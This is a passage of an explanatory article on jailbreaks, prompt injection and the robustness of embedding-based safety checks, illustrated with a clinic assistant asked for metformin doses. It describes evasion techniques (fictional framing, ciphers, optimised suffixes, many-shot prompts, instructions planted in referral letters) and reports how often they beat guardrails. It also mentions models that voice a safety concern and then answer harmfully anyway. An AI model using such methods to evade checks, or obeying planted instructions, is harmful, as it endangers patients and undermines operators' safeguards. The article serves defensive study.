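# Adversarial manipulation of language models and the robustness of embedding-based safety checks

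## What counts as manipulating a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train such models to decline some requests, and the organisations that deploy them add further rules. Adversarial manipulation means wording a request, or planting text in something the model will read, to make the model break these restrictions. Defenders respond with better training and with separate safety checks on the model's input or output. One check that needs relatively little computing power converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and blocks the text if its embedding is close to those of known harmful examples. How well such checks withstand deliberate evasion matters a good deal in medicine, where a wrong reply can injure someone.

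Suppose an assistant on a diabetes clinic's website may explain medicines but not prescribe them. A patient asks what metformin does and which side effects are common, and the clinic's rules permit an answer. The patient then asks how many milligrams to start taking tonight, which the rules forbid the assistant to answer. *CareGuardAI* (2026), which describes a safety system for patient-facing medical assistants, counts stating a dose or telling someone to start a drug as a violation, and gives referral to a clinician as the safe reply. Finally, the patient asks for help with a nursing exercise about the correct starting dose for an imaginary person with the patient's own age, weight and blood results. The request is now worded as an educational one, but a full answer would give the patient the same dose.

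A system's normative boundary is the line between what its rules allow it to say or do and what they forbid. The questions about side effects and about tonight's dose fall on opposite sides of this boundary, although they share a drug, a speaker and much of their vocabulary. A contrastive pair is two texts that match in topic, length and style, but only one of them breaks the rule. Researchers can use such pairs to test whether a check responds to the rule or only to the topic.

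### Where the boundary comes from

No single authority decides which requests are unacceptable. The law in many countries protects medical records and allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs. Professional ethics overlaps with the law but goes further. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of unsafe medical requests. A conscientious doctor would refuse, without needing to check the law, its requests for a patient's records on the pretext of public interest and for the opioid dose that would make a patient addicted.

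The operator, meaning the clinic or company that runs the assistant, adds its own policy, and the model's developer adds another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. At the top are root rules, which nobody can override and which cover matters such as direct physical harm and breaking the law. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's, then guidelines that context alone can override. Text inside a quoted document or a tool's output has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives examples from both ends of this ranking. Hard safety rules override a request for help with a bomb, while a user who asks to be roasted can generally set aside the default against abuse.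 Anthropic may also give its Claude models supplementary guidelines on particular matters, such as medical advice.

Training turns these rules into behaviour imperfectly. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. A model's trained tendency to refuse can therefore differ from the written rules, and an attacker needs to find only one case where it does.

The text of a prompt is therefore not enough to determine whether it is manipulation. The nursing exercise would be an ordinary request in a tool for nursing students, as would the blunt question about a starting dose in a tool for hospital pharmacists. The harm a prompt can do also depends on the deployment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous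 in an agent that can write to a database. So a check tuned for one deployment may be wrong for the next, even if the model is the same.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and honest mistakes

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, as in the disguised nursing exercise. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text or images that the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters, and an outsider adds hidden text to one letter telling the model to leave out a drug allergy. The clinician who asked for the summary has done nothing wrong, and the harm falls on the patient.

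Jailbreaks and indirect injection differ in who attacks and, usually, in who is harmed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the model's primary user. The victim of a jailbreak can be hard to identify (*Beware EviLLM*, 2026). In the metformin case, the patient is both the attacker and the person at risk.

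Sources disagree on how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. NIST also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. An earlier edition of its taxonomy classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the terms by mechanism. In their account, a jailbreak makes the model violate a safety policy, an injection makes it treat the attacker's content as instructions, and one attack can do both. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks, divides them by where the instructions enter, and reserves injection for those that arrive through web pages, files and other outside data. Dividing by attacker is useful to anyone designing a check, because it determines which text needs checking. A filter applied only to the user's messages would miss an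 attack in the referral letter. Research has focused much more on attacks by users. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* counts 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking across 712 papers, against 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds authority which an outsider can steer it into using on their behalf. Written rules may say that a document such as a referral letter has no authority over the model, but nothing in the technology enforces those rules.

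Plain error is different from both attacks. If a model interprets a pharmacist's question correctly but gives the wrong dose, nobody has manipulated it. OpenAI classes such a mistake as an execution error, separate from harmful instructions by users and cases where a third party misleads the model. NIST leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its taxonomy. The patient may not see the difference, but it matters to the defender because more accurate models would make fewer of these errors and might do little about attacks.

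Badly phrased legitimate requests are harder to classify. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets may ask only how much is fatal, without giving context or thinking about how the question looks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define an attack as an intentional action and allow that someone can also trigger a weakness by accident, so by their definition the parent is not attacking the model. But a check has little to go on except the text, and the text doesn't show what the user intends. Blocking or refusing a legitimate request like the parent's is called over-refusal. A real nursing student might also cross the boundary innocently by bringing the exercise to the clinic's patient website, where the same boundary applies to the student as to the patient in disguise. The attacker differs from these users by persistently rewording a blocked request until something gets through.

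### What the attacker knows and can do

How hard that rewording is depends on the attacker's access to the model. Security researchers classify attackers as black-box, gray-box or white-box, and Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to language models in *SoK*. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a security term for a survey. A black-box attacker can send text and read replies. A gray-box attacker also gets some limited information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, or weights, and can compute which changes to the input would move the output in the desired direction.

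Most members of the public would have only black-box access if they tried to attack a model. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Safety Context Injection*. The attacker writes prompts and sees the final response, but a defending component examines each prompt first, and the attacker knows nothing about that component except what its behaviour reveals. Attackers can still do a lot with this access. NIST distinguishes attackers who obtain a classifier's confidence scores from those who obtain only its final decision, and reports that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An application that displays a risk score next to its refusals helps the attacker, because the score shows whether a rewording has helped even when the request is still blocked.

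An attacker may know much more about the safety check than about the model, or the reverse, and with embedding checks this will often happen. An encoder is the program that turns text into an embedding, and it is "frozen" if the defender uses it without further training. Many encoders are free to download. If a clinic pairs a closed commercial model with a public frozen encoder, an attacker may have all of the encoder's weights and none of the model's. To reproduce the check, the attacker lacks only the clinic's stored examples and cut-off score. NIST's account of gray-box attacks includes a similar case, in which the attacker knows the feature representation a classifier uses, and names healthcare among the fields where that assumption is important. The hardest case is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it.

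Attackers differ in what they can control as well as in what they know. Some control only their own messages, others control a web page or document that the model will later retrieve, and a few can tamper with training data or the model itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven such positions, the last being an insider with access to logs and settings, and note that a single adversary may move through several of them.

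### Where a check sits and how it decides

A guardrail is a component outside the model's training that allows, blocks or escalates inputs or outputs. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort them first by position. A check before the model screens the prompt and avoids generating an answer to anything it blocks. A check inside the model uses the model's internal numbers while it processes the text, so it can't be used on most commercial models that customers reach only over the internet. A check after the model examines the finished reply, so the user has to wait for the check to finish.

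Manipulation can be easier to detect after the model has responded than before. The disguised nursing exercise looks like coursework when it is submitted, but once the model has answered, the exchange contains a drug name and a number of milligrams, which is much easier to recognise. However, Hong and colleagues note that a check at this stage cannot undo actions that a model with access to tools has already taken. Goh and colleagues therefore want health systems to validate inputs, check outputs and any proposed action, and send high-impact steps, such as changes to a clinical record, to a human for approval.

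Guardrails also differ in how they decide, and four kinds matter most here.

Rules are lists of forbidden words or patterns. They are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they fail on wording that their authors did not foresee.

Embedding checks compare texts by content. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which often has several hundred entries. The encoder is trained to place texts with similar content close together. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow from a common origin, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The defender stores some embeddings as anchors, each representing one example or the average of a group, and compares every new text with them. The obvious worry in the clinic example is that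 all three of the patient's requests may well lie close together simply because they concern metformin.

Activation checks use activations, the values inside the language model while it processes a text, rather than the output of a separate encoder. A common method is a linear probe, a single direction in the space of these values. The dot product of the probe and the activations (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives a risk score. Probes also work on embeddings.

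An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a text breaks a rule. It can consider context and give reasons, and Wang and colleagues rate this kind of check highly for both, but it needs much more computing than other kinds. It also has a language model's weaknesses, and NIST warns that such detectors can be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. To save money, a defender can build a cascade, in which a cheap check settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive check.

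Wang and colleagues use three classes rather than four. Their "model-based" class includes embedding checks, activation checks, and classifiers with fine-tuned encoders. Separating embedding checks from activation checks makes sense when considering what an attacker must know, because an outsider can compute a public encoder's output but can't see a closed model's activations.

### Counting successes and failures

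Suppose a clinic uses a check to screen texts before they reach its model, and tests it on 1,000 texts, 100 of which are attempts to get something forbidden.

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of violations that the check catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Violations are rare in real use, so even a 5 percent false positive rate can mean that the check blocks far more legitimate messages than violations. If only 100 messages in 100,000 broke the rules, the same check would catch 80 of them and block 4,995 legitimate messages, about 62 for every violation caught.

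Both figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the check blocks a text. Lowering it catches more violations but also blocks more permitted texts. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every violation scores above every permitted text. Suppose three violations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three permitted texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The violation scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 8/9 (about 0.89). A high AUC does not guarantee good recall at a false positive rate acceptable to a clinic, because it averages over thresholds that no clinic would choose.

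Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result, which can be smaller than the share that the check misses. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange pass and the model then produces harmful content. If the clinic's model refuses 12 of the 20 violations that the check misses, 8 of the 100 attempts succeed, and the attack success rate is 8 percent.

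Evaluators must also decide what counts as the forbidden result. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, compares the reply with the original harmful request rather than the reworded prompt, because rewording may have changed the prompt beyond recognition. The choice of comparison affects the measured success rate, which changed when Hong and colleagues had automated judges rescore identical outputs using different descriptions of the harmful behaviour.

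Their main experiment, which covered 11 models and 20 attacks, gives another reason to interpret the figure cautiously. On the models the researchers ran themselves, 20.3 percent of prompts got a harmful answer when put plainly but a harmless one after an attack had rewritten them. On commercial models, the share was 4.2 percent. Models sometimes appeared to resist an attack because the rewritten request was too difficult for them to follow.

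## How manipulative prompts work

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and it absorbs what that text contains, including much that its developers don't want it to repeat. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In one popular method, people compare several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its replies score well. The people comparing replies usually judge them by how helpful, honest and harmless they are.

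Xu and colleagues summarise an early analysis that traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to help with coursework and to withhold a dose, and the disguised nursing exercise on the clinic's website brings the two into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers fewer languages, formats and situations than the model understands. A model can learn Morse code or Swahili from its original training text without seeing a refusal in either.

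### Norms in conflict

The philosopher Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, regards competing norms as the harder problem to solve. A normative conflict arises when norms require two things of someone who can't do both. People can usually settle such a conflict by deliberating. They start with prima facie duties, which carry some weight but give way to stronger ones, and work out what they ought to do all things considered. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident, and the duty to prevent the accident takes priority.

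According to Millière, preference training gives a model dispositions to help and to avoid harm, but no reliable way to weigh one against the other in unfamiliar cases. The reply then depends on which disposition the prompt's wording activates more strongly, so an attacker can influence the reply by choosing the wording.

Millière calls the resulting alignment shallow in two senses. First, it leaves the unwanted abilities in place and mainly changes the first few words of replies to sensitive prompts, so a little further training, sometimes on innocent examples, can bring the harmful behaviour back. Second, it generalises only locally. A model that has learned to refuse a request about bombs will probably refuse one about missiles, but it may comply with either if the request creates a conflict unlike those in its training.

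Millière rejects the objection that models fail to notice absurd stories, because they readily call such stories odd when asked about them directly, and many successful attacks are plausible. The nursing exercise is a plausible attack, since it would create the same conflict if a real student sent it. A second objection is that con artists fool people in much the same way, by setting a duty to help a colleague against a duty to protect information. Millière accepts the parallel but holds that people resist better when they have time to think, and that training improves their resistance.

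*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews studies of value conflicts and concludes that models do show structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. This qualifies Millière's picture of a model that has only competing dispositions and no stable way to resolve conflicts between them, though an attacker could still exploit the dependence on elicitation. Some of the conflict also comes from the rules models are given. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios in which two legitimate principles could not both be satisfied. Where the models' answers diverged sharply, the written specifications often contained contradictions or ambiguities, which better deliberation by the model would not remove.

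### Whether reasoning models deliberate

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can train them to consult safety rules in those steps. If Millière is right about what is missing, these models should be harder to manipulate.

When the rules are clear, models that reason more before answering are harder to manipulate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) varied how much two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. Many of the tasks had a single right answer, such as a sum accompanied by planted text that tried to make the model output a different number. For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate generally fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest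 level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between differed little.

With requests for harmful information, however, an automated attacker that could reword each request succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Early on, the attacker usually removed the stated bad intention, which often left a question that the model's policy allowed. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between their grader and the policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't repair a vague one. A clinic's rule against stating doses is closer to a clear law than a general instruction to be careful with medical advice is.

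Other results suggest that much of the visible deliberation has little effect. Millière found that DeepSeek R1 could raise a safety concern in its reasoning and then give the harmful answer anyway. Sometimes it set out the forbidden material in its reasoning and then refused in the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured the effect of reasoning in four open models. They could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the models' internal values at the first token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. When the reasoning text swung between refusing and complying, 71 to 92 percent of the swings had no significant effect on the outcome. Switching reasoning on left the usual response unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering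 harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since some requests are easy to judge. Their models were also of moderate size. But other studies report weaker versions of the same difficulty. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports attack success rates of 17.9 and 15.2 percent for two reasoning models told to adopt various personalities, and the model that reasoned at greater length did no better. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety in successful refusals, but that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers the partial explanation that extra reasoning helps when an attack resembles something in the model's training, so models that are already robust gain most. Reasoning appears to help a model apply a rule it has learned well, but there is much less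 evidence that it supplies the all-things-considered judgement Millière has in mind.

### What each kind of attack changes

Most successful attacks combine several methods, but the methods leave different evidence for a detector.

An attacker can use framing to request the same information while changing who appears to be asking or why. The attacker may put the request in a story, give the model a role to play, or claim a profession. The wording is fluent and may match what an honest person would write, so there is little sign of manipulation. At best, a check can detect a mismatch between the framing and the request, such as a short story that needs an exact number of milligrams.

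An attacker can disguise a request by changing its spelling, encoding or language while keeping its meaning intact for any reader who can decode it. The change is easy to see but hard to interpret, because many honest patients misspell drug names or write in Turkish. The disguise also hinders the attacker, because the target model must be able to decode it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that less capable models mostly fail at decoding, while more capable ones tend to lose more accuracy on tasks that demand more reasoning. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, performance fell by 40 percent on average. Euphemism disguises a request without a visible sign, because every word is ordinary and only what the words refer to is hidden.

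Machine-optimised attacks leave the request unchanged and add text found by automated search. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in 2023, uses the model's weights to search for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Millière argues that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, which would make the opening a natural target. The suffix usually looks like nonsense, which a detector can try to measure.

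The usual measure is perplexity, which indicates how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the preceding tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. If a 30-token question of this kind gains a 20-token suffix, each token of which had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 600. With only one such token, it rises to about 26, which a clinic could hardly distinguish from the perplexity of a question containing a rare drug name.

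Fluent reframing has no such signature because the whole prompt is ordinary prose. A filter for odd text can therefore work well against optimised strings but do nothing to stop the nursing exercise. Automated attacks can also be readable. Xu and colleagues describe AutoDAN, a method that automatically searches for readable jailbreaks and evades simple perplexity filters. It therefore matters which of these two kinds of input any later defence was tested on. Millière considers meaningless strings much easier to stop, since a dedicated classifier can recognise them, and knows of no universal way to detect attacks that exploit conflicting norms.

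An attacker can split a request over several turns so that no single message has to state the overall goal. The attacker may begin with harmless questions and build up a pattern that the model then continues. A check that scores each message separately may miss this, because the evidence is in how the conversation develops. A related method from 2024, many-shot jailbreaking, fills one prompt with many invented examples of compliance, which makes it unusually long and repetitive. Zaremba and colleagues found that this method succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on harmful requests to the o1 models, but up to 25 percent after a small grammatical change to the requests. On closer inspection, they judged many of those cases ambiguous.

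In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, file or referral letter. A detector can look for text that gives the model orders in a place that should hold only information. These orders need not resemble a harmful request. For example, an instruction to leave an allergy out of a summary contains no dangerous knowledge and is harmful only because of the task the model is doing. When Zaremba and colleagues planted instructions in web pages, more reasoning by the model reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. However, the planted instruction only required the model to produce one fixed word, so it was unusually easy to recognise.

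### Fifteen guardrails under attack

Guardrails are often language models themselves, and these attacks work on them too. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrails and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral. They used 100 blatantly unsafe requests in English and 100 safe ones as a control. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that two of the guardrails missed. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B is by far the most downloaded, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B is from a family that did comparatively well. Where an attack had several variants, the figure assumes that the attacker chose the best one for each request.

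| Form of the unsafe request | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Misspelled keywords | 20 | 5 |
| Euphemism | 32 | 6 |
| Published template using nested fiction | 15 | 2 |
| Same template, reworded | 68 | 52 |
| Ciphers | 100 | 100 |
| One optimised token | 54 | 13 |
| Four optimised tokens | 100 | 98 |

The two rows on nested fiction are the most informative. Rewording the attack without changing its logic raised the share of requests that Granite Guardian missed from 2 percent to 52 percent. Bassani and Sanchez infer that the model's training data may have included the published template or something like it.

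The results for safe requests support the same conclusion. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged 1 percent of them in plain form, 27 percent when the researchers replaced a letter in each keyword, and 92 percent when they swapped letters for similar-looking characters. MD-Judge, an academic guardrail, caught every unsafe request inside 84 jailbreak templates collected from the internet, but it also flagged 89 percent of the safe requests inside the same templates. Some of those templates may be objectionable themselves, which would justify some of the flags. Even so, a guardrail can achieve high recall under attack just by detecting the templates or altered spelling, and in a clinic such a guardrail would block patients who make typing errors.

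Ciphers show this most clearly. Twelve of the 15 models failed to flag any unsafe requests in at least one of three common encodings. When a model flagged all the encoded unsafe requests, it often flagged all the encoded safe ones too, so it was evidently reacting to the encoding itself.

The tokens were a severe test because the researchers optimised them against each guardrail. With one token, unsafe requests got past the guardrails 44.5 percent of the time on average. The study also did not measure whether the models behind the guardrails would have refused the requests. On the other hand, the requests were blatant, and subtler ones would probably have got through more often. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used a wider range of material, with 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. The best of the ten public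 guardrails it tested classified 85.3 percent of the prompts correctly.

### Attacks across ten languages

If safety training covers some languages poorly, plain harmful requests should succeed more often in those languages. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with six models, ten languages and two standard sets of harmful requests. They sent each request unmodified and then with each of two attacks. One attack rewrote the request as a formula in symbolic logic, and the other added rules against refusing and a string optimised for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An LLM judge labelled the replies.

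On the smaller set, which had 200 requests, the open model Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe replies to 13.5 percent of plain requests in English and 49.5 percent in Telugu. The logic attack reversed the order, drawing unsafe replies to 66.5 percent of requests in English and 27 percent in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand English well enough to follow the disguised request, but their safety training doesn't cover requests disguised this way. This would be an example of mismatched generalisation in the language that safety training covers best.

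The exclusion of invalid replies may also explain part of the reversal. The unsafe rates leave out replies that the judge marked as invalid, so a model that garbled a Telugu formula would appear safe. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem when rewritten requests were too difficult for their models.

The pattern also varies by model. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 8 percent or less of plain requests in every language, but to 61 percent of English requests under the logic attack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to only 6 percent of English requests under the same attack. The attack with the optimised string never succeeded against Claude in English, but it succeeded 44 percent of the time in Turkish and 47.5 percent in Swahili, so testing only in English would have missed this weakness.

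Atil and colleagues also trained small classifiers on embeddings of one model's replies to plain requests. Under the logic attack, one classifier caught 96 percent of bad replies, and 79 percent of the replies it flagged were bad. On other models' replies to plain requests, it caught 89 percent of bad replies, but only 55 percent of those it flagged were bad. Attacks may therefore change replies in a recognisable way, but some of the difference arises only because bad replies are more common under attack.

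### How current models differ

The famous jailbreaks of 2023 were often single blocks of text that people shared online and that worked on many models. Developers have since trained models to resist them, and Millière notes that two of the best known no longer work on ChatGPT. The models in the guardrail and language studies are at least a year old. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time testers at its AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets round a model's rules in general, had risen about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps.

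These gains are uneven across subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of dangers. A developer's results on biological weapons are therefore a poor guide to how firmly the same model will refuse to state a metformin dose.

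## How an embedding-based check reaches a decision

An embedding-based check converts a text into a vector, computes a score from the vector, and compares the score with a threshold. The conversion is much the same in every system, but the scoring formulas differ. Each formula works well only if the vectors of harmful texts are arranged in a particular way relative to other vectors.

### From a message to a vector

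*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete check that runs on the defender's own machine. It first finds and decodes any passages in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, because embedding models tend to place encoded passages near harmless text. Without this step, the check caught only 7 percent of encoded harmful prompts.

A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, and the encoder computes a vector for each one. Each vector also depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "dose" gets a different vector in a question about tablets than in a remark about a dose of bad luck. The encoder in this check, BGE-small, has about 33 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and its vectors have 384 entries.

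The check has to merge the token vectors into one. Ahmed and colleagues average them: e = (1/n) Σ vᵢ for n tokens. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026), a design for clinical assistants, does the same with a small encoder, MiniLM, but with the larger BGE-Large it uses only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Averaging dampens noise, such as a meaningless suffix, but it can also dampen the signal from a hidden instruction. A 20-token instruction in a 400-token referral letter supplies only 5 percent of the vectors in the average. Encoders also have a maximum input length. Two of those tested in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) stop at 256 and 384 tokens, so a defender must split a long letter into pieces or leave its end unchecked.

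Finally, the check divides the vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every vector now has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking anchors by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

### A worked example

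Suppose the clinic stores one harmful anchor, h = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one benign anchor, b = (0, 0.6, 0.8). For each new text q, the check computes cos(q, h) − cos(q, b) and blocks the text if the result is above 0. These vectors are invented, and real ones have hundreds of entries.

| Text | q | cos(q, h) | cos(q, b) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Rightly blocked |
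| Legitimate question on the same topic | (0.64, 0.6, 0.48) | 0.872 | 0.744 | 0.128 | Wrongly blocked |
| Harmful request in a professional frame | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.744 | 0.872 | −0.128 | Wrongly allowed |

For the plain request, cos(q, h) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

Both anchors have 0.6 as their middle entry, so that entry cancels in the subtraction, and the score reduces to 0.8 times the difference between the first and third entries. The middle entry could stand for the shared topic of metformin, the first for a blunt demand for a dose, and the third for the vocabulary of coursework, although the entries of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The subtraction removes the topic and leaves the framing, and the nursing exercise passes the check because its framing resembles coursework.

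Moving the threshold doesn't help because the legitimate question scores higher than the disguised request. Any threshold low enough to catch the disguised request also blocks the legitimate question. The AUC over these three texts is only 0.5, even though the check catches the plain request by a wide margin.

### Closeness to known attacks

The simplest formulas leave out the benign anchor. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, store 13,811 known attack prompts in English. The score of a new text is its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

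s(q) = maxᵢ cos(q, hᵢ)

The encoder handles several languages, so the English bank can in principle catch a translated attack. The method assumes that malicious intent forms a connected region in embedding space. That region can have any shape, provided the bank covers it densely enough that every new attack has a near neighbour. Harmless texts must also fall outside the region, because the formula has no term for how close a text is to something harmless.

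Adding an anchor to the bank can raise a text's highest similarity but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the recall and the false positive rate can only stay the same or rise. A harmless text that is flagged because it lies close to an attack will therefore stay flagged as the bank grows. When Alanova and colleagues used the whole bank instead of a quarter of it, recall on the English prompts in one dataset rose from 95 to 98 percent, and the false positive rate rose from 63 to 80 percent.

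A defender can also replace the bank of embeddings with a single average. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares each prompt with the average embedding of known unsafe prompts. This suits a harmful class whose embeddings form one compact cluster, far from those of other prompts.

If the class has another shape, the score may rank texts in the wrong order. Kadadekar explains that the check needs the direction along which harmful texts differ from benign ones, but an average gives only a location. Suppose μₕ and μ_b are the averages of the harmful and benign embeddings, before any rescaling. Each average has a length below 1 unless all the texts in its group have the same embedding, and the length shrinks as the group becomes more scattered. Harmful texts have a mean score of ‖μₕ‖, the length of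 their average. Benign texts have a mean score of μ_b · μₕ / ‖μₕ‖, which can be larger. If the harmful texts are scattered enough that their average has length 0.5, and the benign texts cluster tightly nearby with a mean score of 0.6, the check ranks the typical benign text as more harmful than the typical harmful one.

Kadadekar makes this argument about an average of safe replies, but the algebra is the same with the labels swapped. The problem also appears in real data. On two human-labeled datasets with safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, similarity to the safe average gave AUCs between 0.46 and 0.55. Subtracting the unsafe average before measuring similarity raised the AUCs to between 0.59 and 0.74 with the same embeddings. Matching the prompts made this a hard test, and a single average should do better where harmful and harmless texts differ in topic.

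### Comparing harmful text with harmless text

With an average for each group, the score becomes cos(q, μₕ) − cos(q, μ_b), as in the worked example. A close relative, the difference in means, subtracts the two averages before rescaling and then projects the text onto the result:

r = (μₕ − μ_b) / ‖μₕ − μ_b‖, and s(q) = q · r

Both formulas are linear probes. When the probe uses the difference in means, the harmful examples used to build it score ‖μₕ − μ_b‖ higher on average than the benign ones, but many individual harmful texts may still score below benign ones.

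*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) applies this formula to activations and notes that it isolates the intended concept only if other features have similar averages in the two groups. If the clinic took its violations from patients' messages and its permitted texts from nursing textbooks, the direction would partly measure whether a text sounds like a patient, and the disguised nursing exercise would get a low score. Contrastive pairs reduce this risk.

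Logistic regression also produces a single direction, but it fits the direction to individual labelled examples instead of computing it from group averages. It calculates z = w · q + c, where training sets the weights w and the constant c, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training can give little weight to features that vary a lot without helping to separate the groups. On Kadadekar's two human-labelled datasets, this method did better than the difference in means, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.84. The conversion from z to p doesn't change the order of the texts, so when Ahmed and colleagues block a text at p = 0.25 or above, this is the same as blocking it at z = −1.1 or above.

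These formulas all divide the space with a flat boundary. To work well, they need most of the harmful texts to lie on one side of it, though those texts don't have to form a cluster. If some harmful texts lie on one side of the benign texts and some on the opposite side, no flat boundary can separate them all from the benign texts.

### Several anchors for each group

Storing several anchors per group allows the boundary to bend. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, sort their safe and unsafe training texts into as many as 300 clusters each, using a standard algorithm called K-means, and store the average of every cluster. For a new text, the check finds the ten nearest anchors in each group and computes a soft distance to them:

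U = −τ ln[(1/10) Σ exp((cos(q, aᵢ) − 1)/τ)]

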